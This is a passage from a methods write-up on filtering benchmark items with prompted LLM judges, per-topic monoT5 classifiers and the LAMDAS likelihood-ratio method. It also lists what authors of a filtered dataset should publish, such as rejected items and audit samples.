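| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini, verdict then grade | 0.437 | 0.422 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.453 | 0.408 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o, verdict then grade | 0.428 | 0.450 | 6.57 |

Splitting the task improved the grades for both models, with GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model, grading better than GPT-4o had with one prompt. The yes-or-no verdicts, which are all a filter needs, improved for GPT-4o mini but got worse for GPT-4o. Both changes come from the wording of the first prompt, because the second only gives grades that count as relevant and so cannot change the verdict. A team that wants only a yes-or-no filter could test the shorter first prompt on its own labels. The second prompt is worthwhile if the team also wants to rank the items it keeps.

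### Classifiers and likelihood ratios

A team can train a small model on its human labels instead of writing a prompt. Gienapp and colleagues took monoT5, an existing model for ranking search results, and trained a separate version for each search topic on 64 to 256 passages labelled by one human assessor. On the 2020 search collection, these models' agreement with the human labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 to 0.88. Prompted models, including GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next, reached 0.32 to 0.58 with two established prompts. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompts raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others.

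This approach may suit a domain filter better than search, because a cybersecurity benchmark needs only one classifier, while a search collection needs one for each of several dozen topics. But cybersecurity is much broader than a single search query, so its classifier may need many more examples. Results were also weaker on Robust04, an older collection unlike the text monoT5 was trained on. Average precision there was only about 0.70 to 0.75 with 64 to 256 labels per topic.

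Finding relevant training examples also takes work. About one in eight of the training passages was relevant, so a set of 128 held about 16 relevant ones. In a pool where 5% of the questions are relevant, people would have to label about 320 random questions to find 16 relevant ones. They would also need a separate labeled set to measure the classifier's accuracy.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDAS*, start from a different position, in which the team has sample texts from the domain but no irrelevant examples and no clear written definition. They learn a short prefix for a small language model, a string of numbers in place of words, that makes the sample texts as probable as possible. They then score each candidate text by how much the prefix raises its probability:

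score = P(text | prefix) / P(text)

They keep texts with a score above 1, meaning those that the prefix makes more probable.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a text belongs to the domain is this score multiplied by the prevalence. Wu and colleagues drop the prevalence because it is the same for every text, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect the cutoff. Taken literally, a score of 1 in a pool where 5% of texts are relevant means a 5% chance of belonging, and a text would need a score of 10 to have an even chance. (The model's own probabilities will not match the pool exactly, so these figures are only a guide.)

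They tested the method by training models on the text it selected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.8 on six coding tests after training on 15 billion selected tokens, compared with 28.7 after training on all 100 billion and 29.6 on a random 15 billion. The best rival selection method reached 34.5. Their method could filter 100 billion tokens in 35 hours on eight GPUs.

These gains don't show that the selected texts belong to the domain. The candidates for this test were already program code, so the method may have been picking out code that resembled the sample texts in style or quality. This can be enough for a training corpus, where the goal is useful text. A benchmark would still need an audit sample to show that its questions are on topic.

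### What a dataset's authors should publish

Fiedler lists what an evaluation with a model as judge should report, including sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, how the authors chose the human-labelled sample, and whether they corrected the results. For a filtered dataset, the useful disclosures would be these:

- the domain definition, the full prompt, the model version, the date, the settings, the number of items per request, the rule for reading replies and the threshold
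- every item in the pool, rejected ones included, with the filter's verdict, score and raw reply
- how the authors drew the audit sample, with each item's chance of selection and both labellers' answers before they settled any differences
- the four outcome counts, before and after weighting, and whether any of the same labels helped to choose the prompt
- which models took part in the selection, and how the ranked models answered the relevant questions found among the rejects

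The rejected items are the most valuable part to publish, because they let other people audit the filter themselves. A researcher who thinks data protection is not cybersecurity could relabel a sample under a narrower definition and measure the filter against the new labels. If copyright or privacy prevents authors from publishing the texts, publishing identifiers with verdicts would still help anyone who can get the texts elsewhere.

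Fiedler also advises authors to weaken their claims when the diagnostics look bad, rather than choose whichever estimate looks best. For example, if they find two missed questions among 300 rejects, they should report that the filter kept between 67% and 98% of the relevant questions, not just the estimate of 88%.
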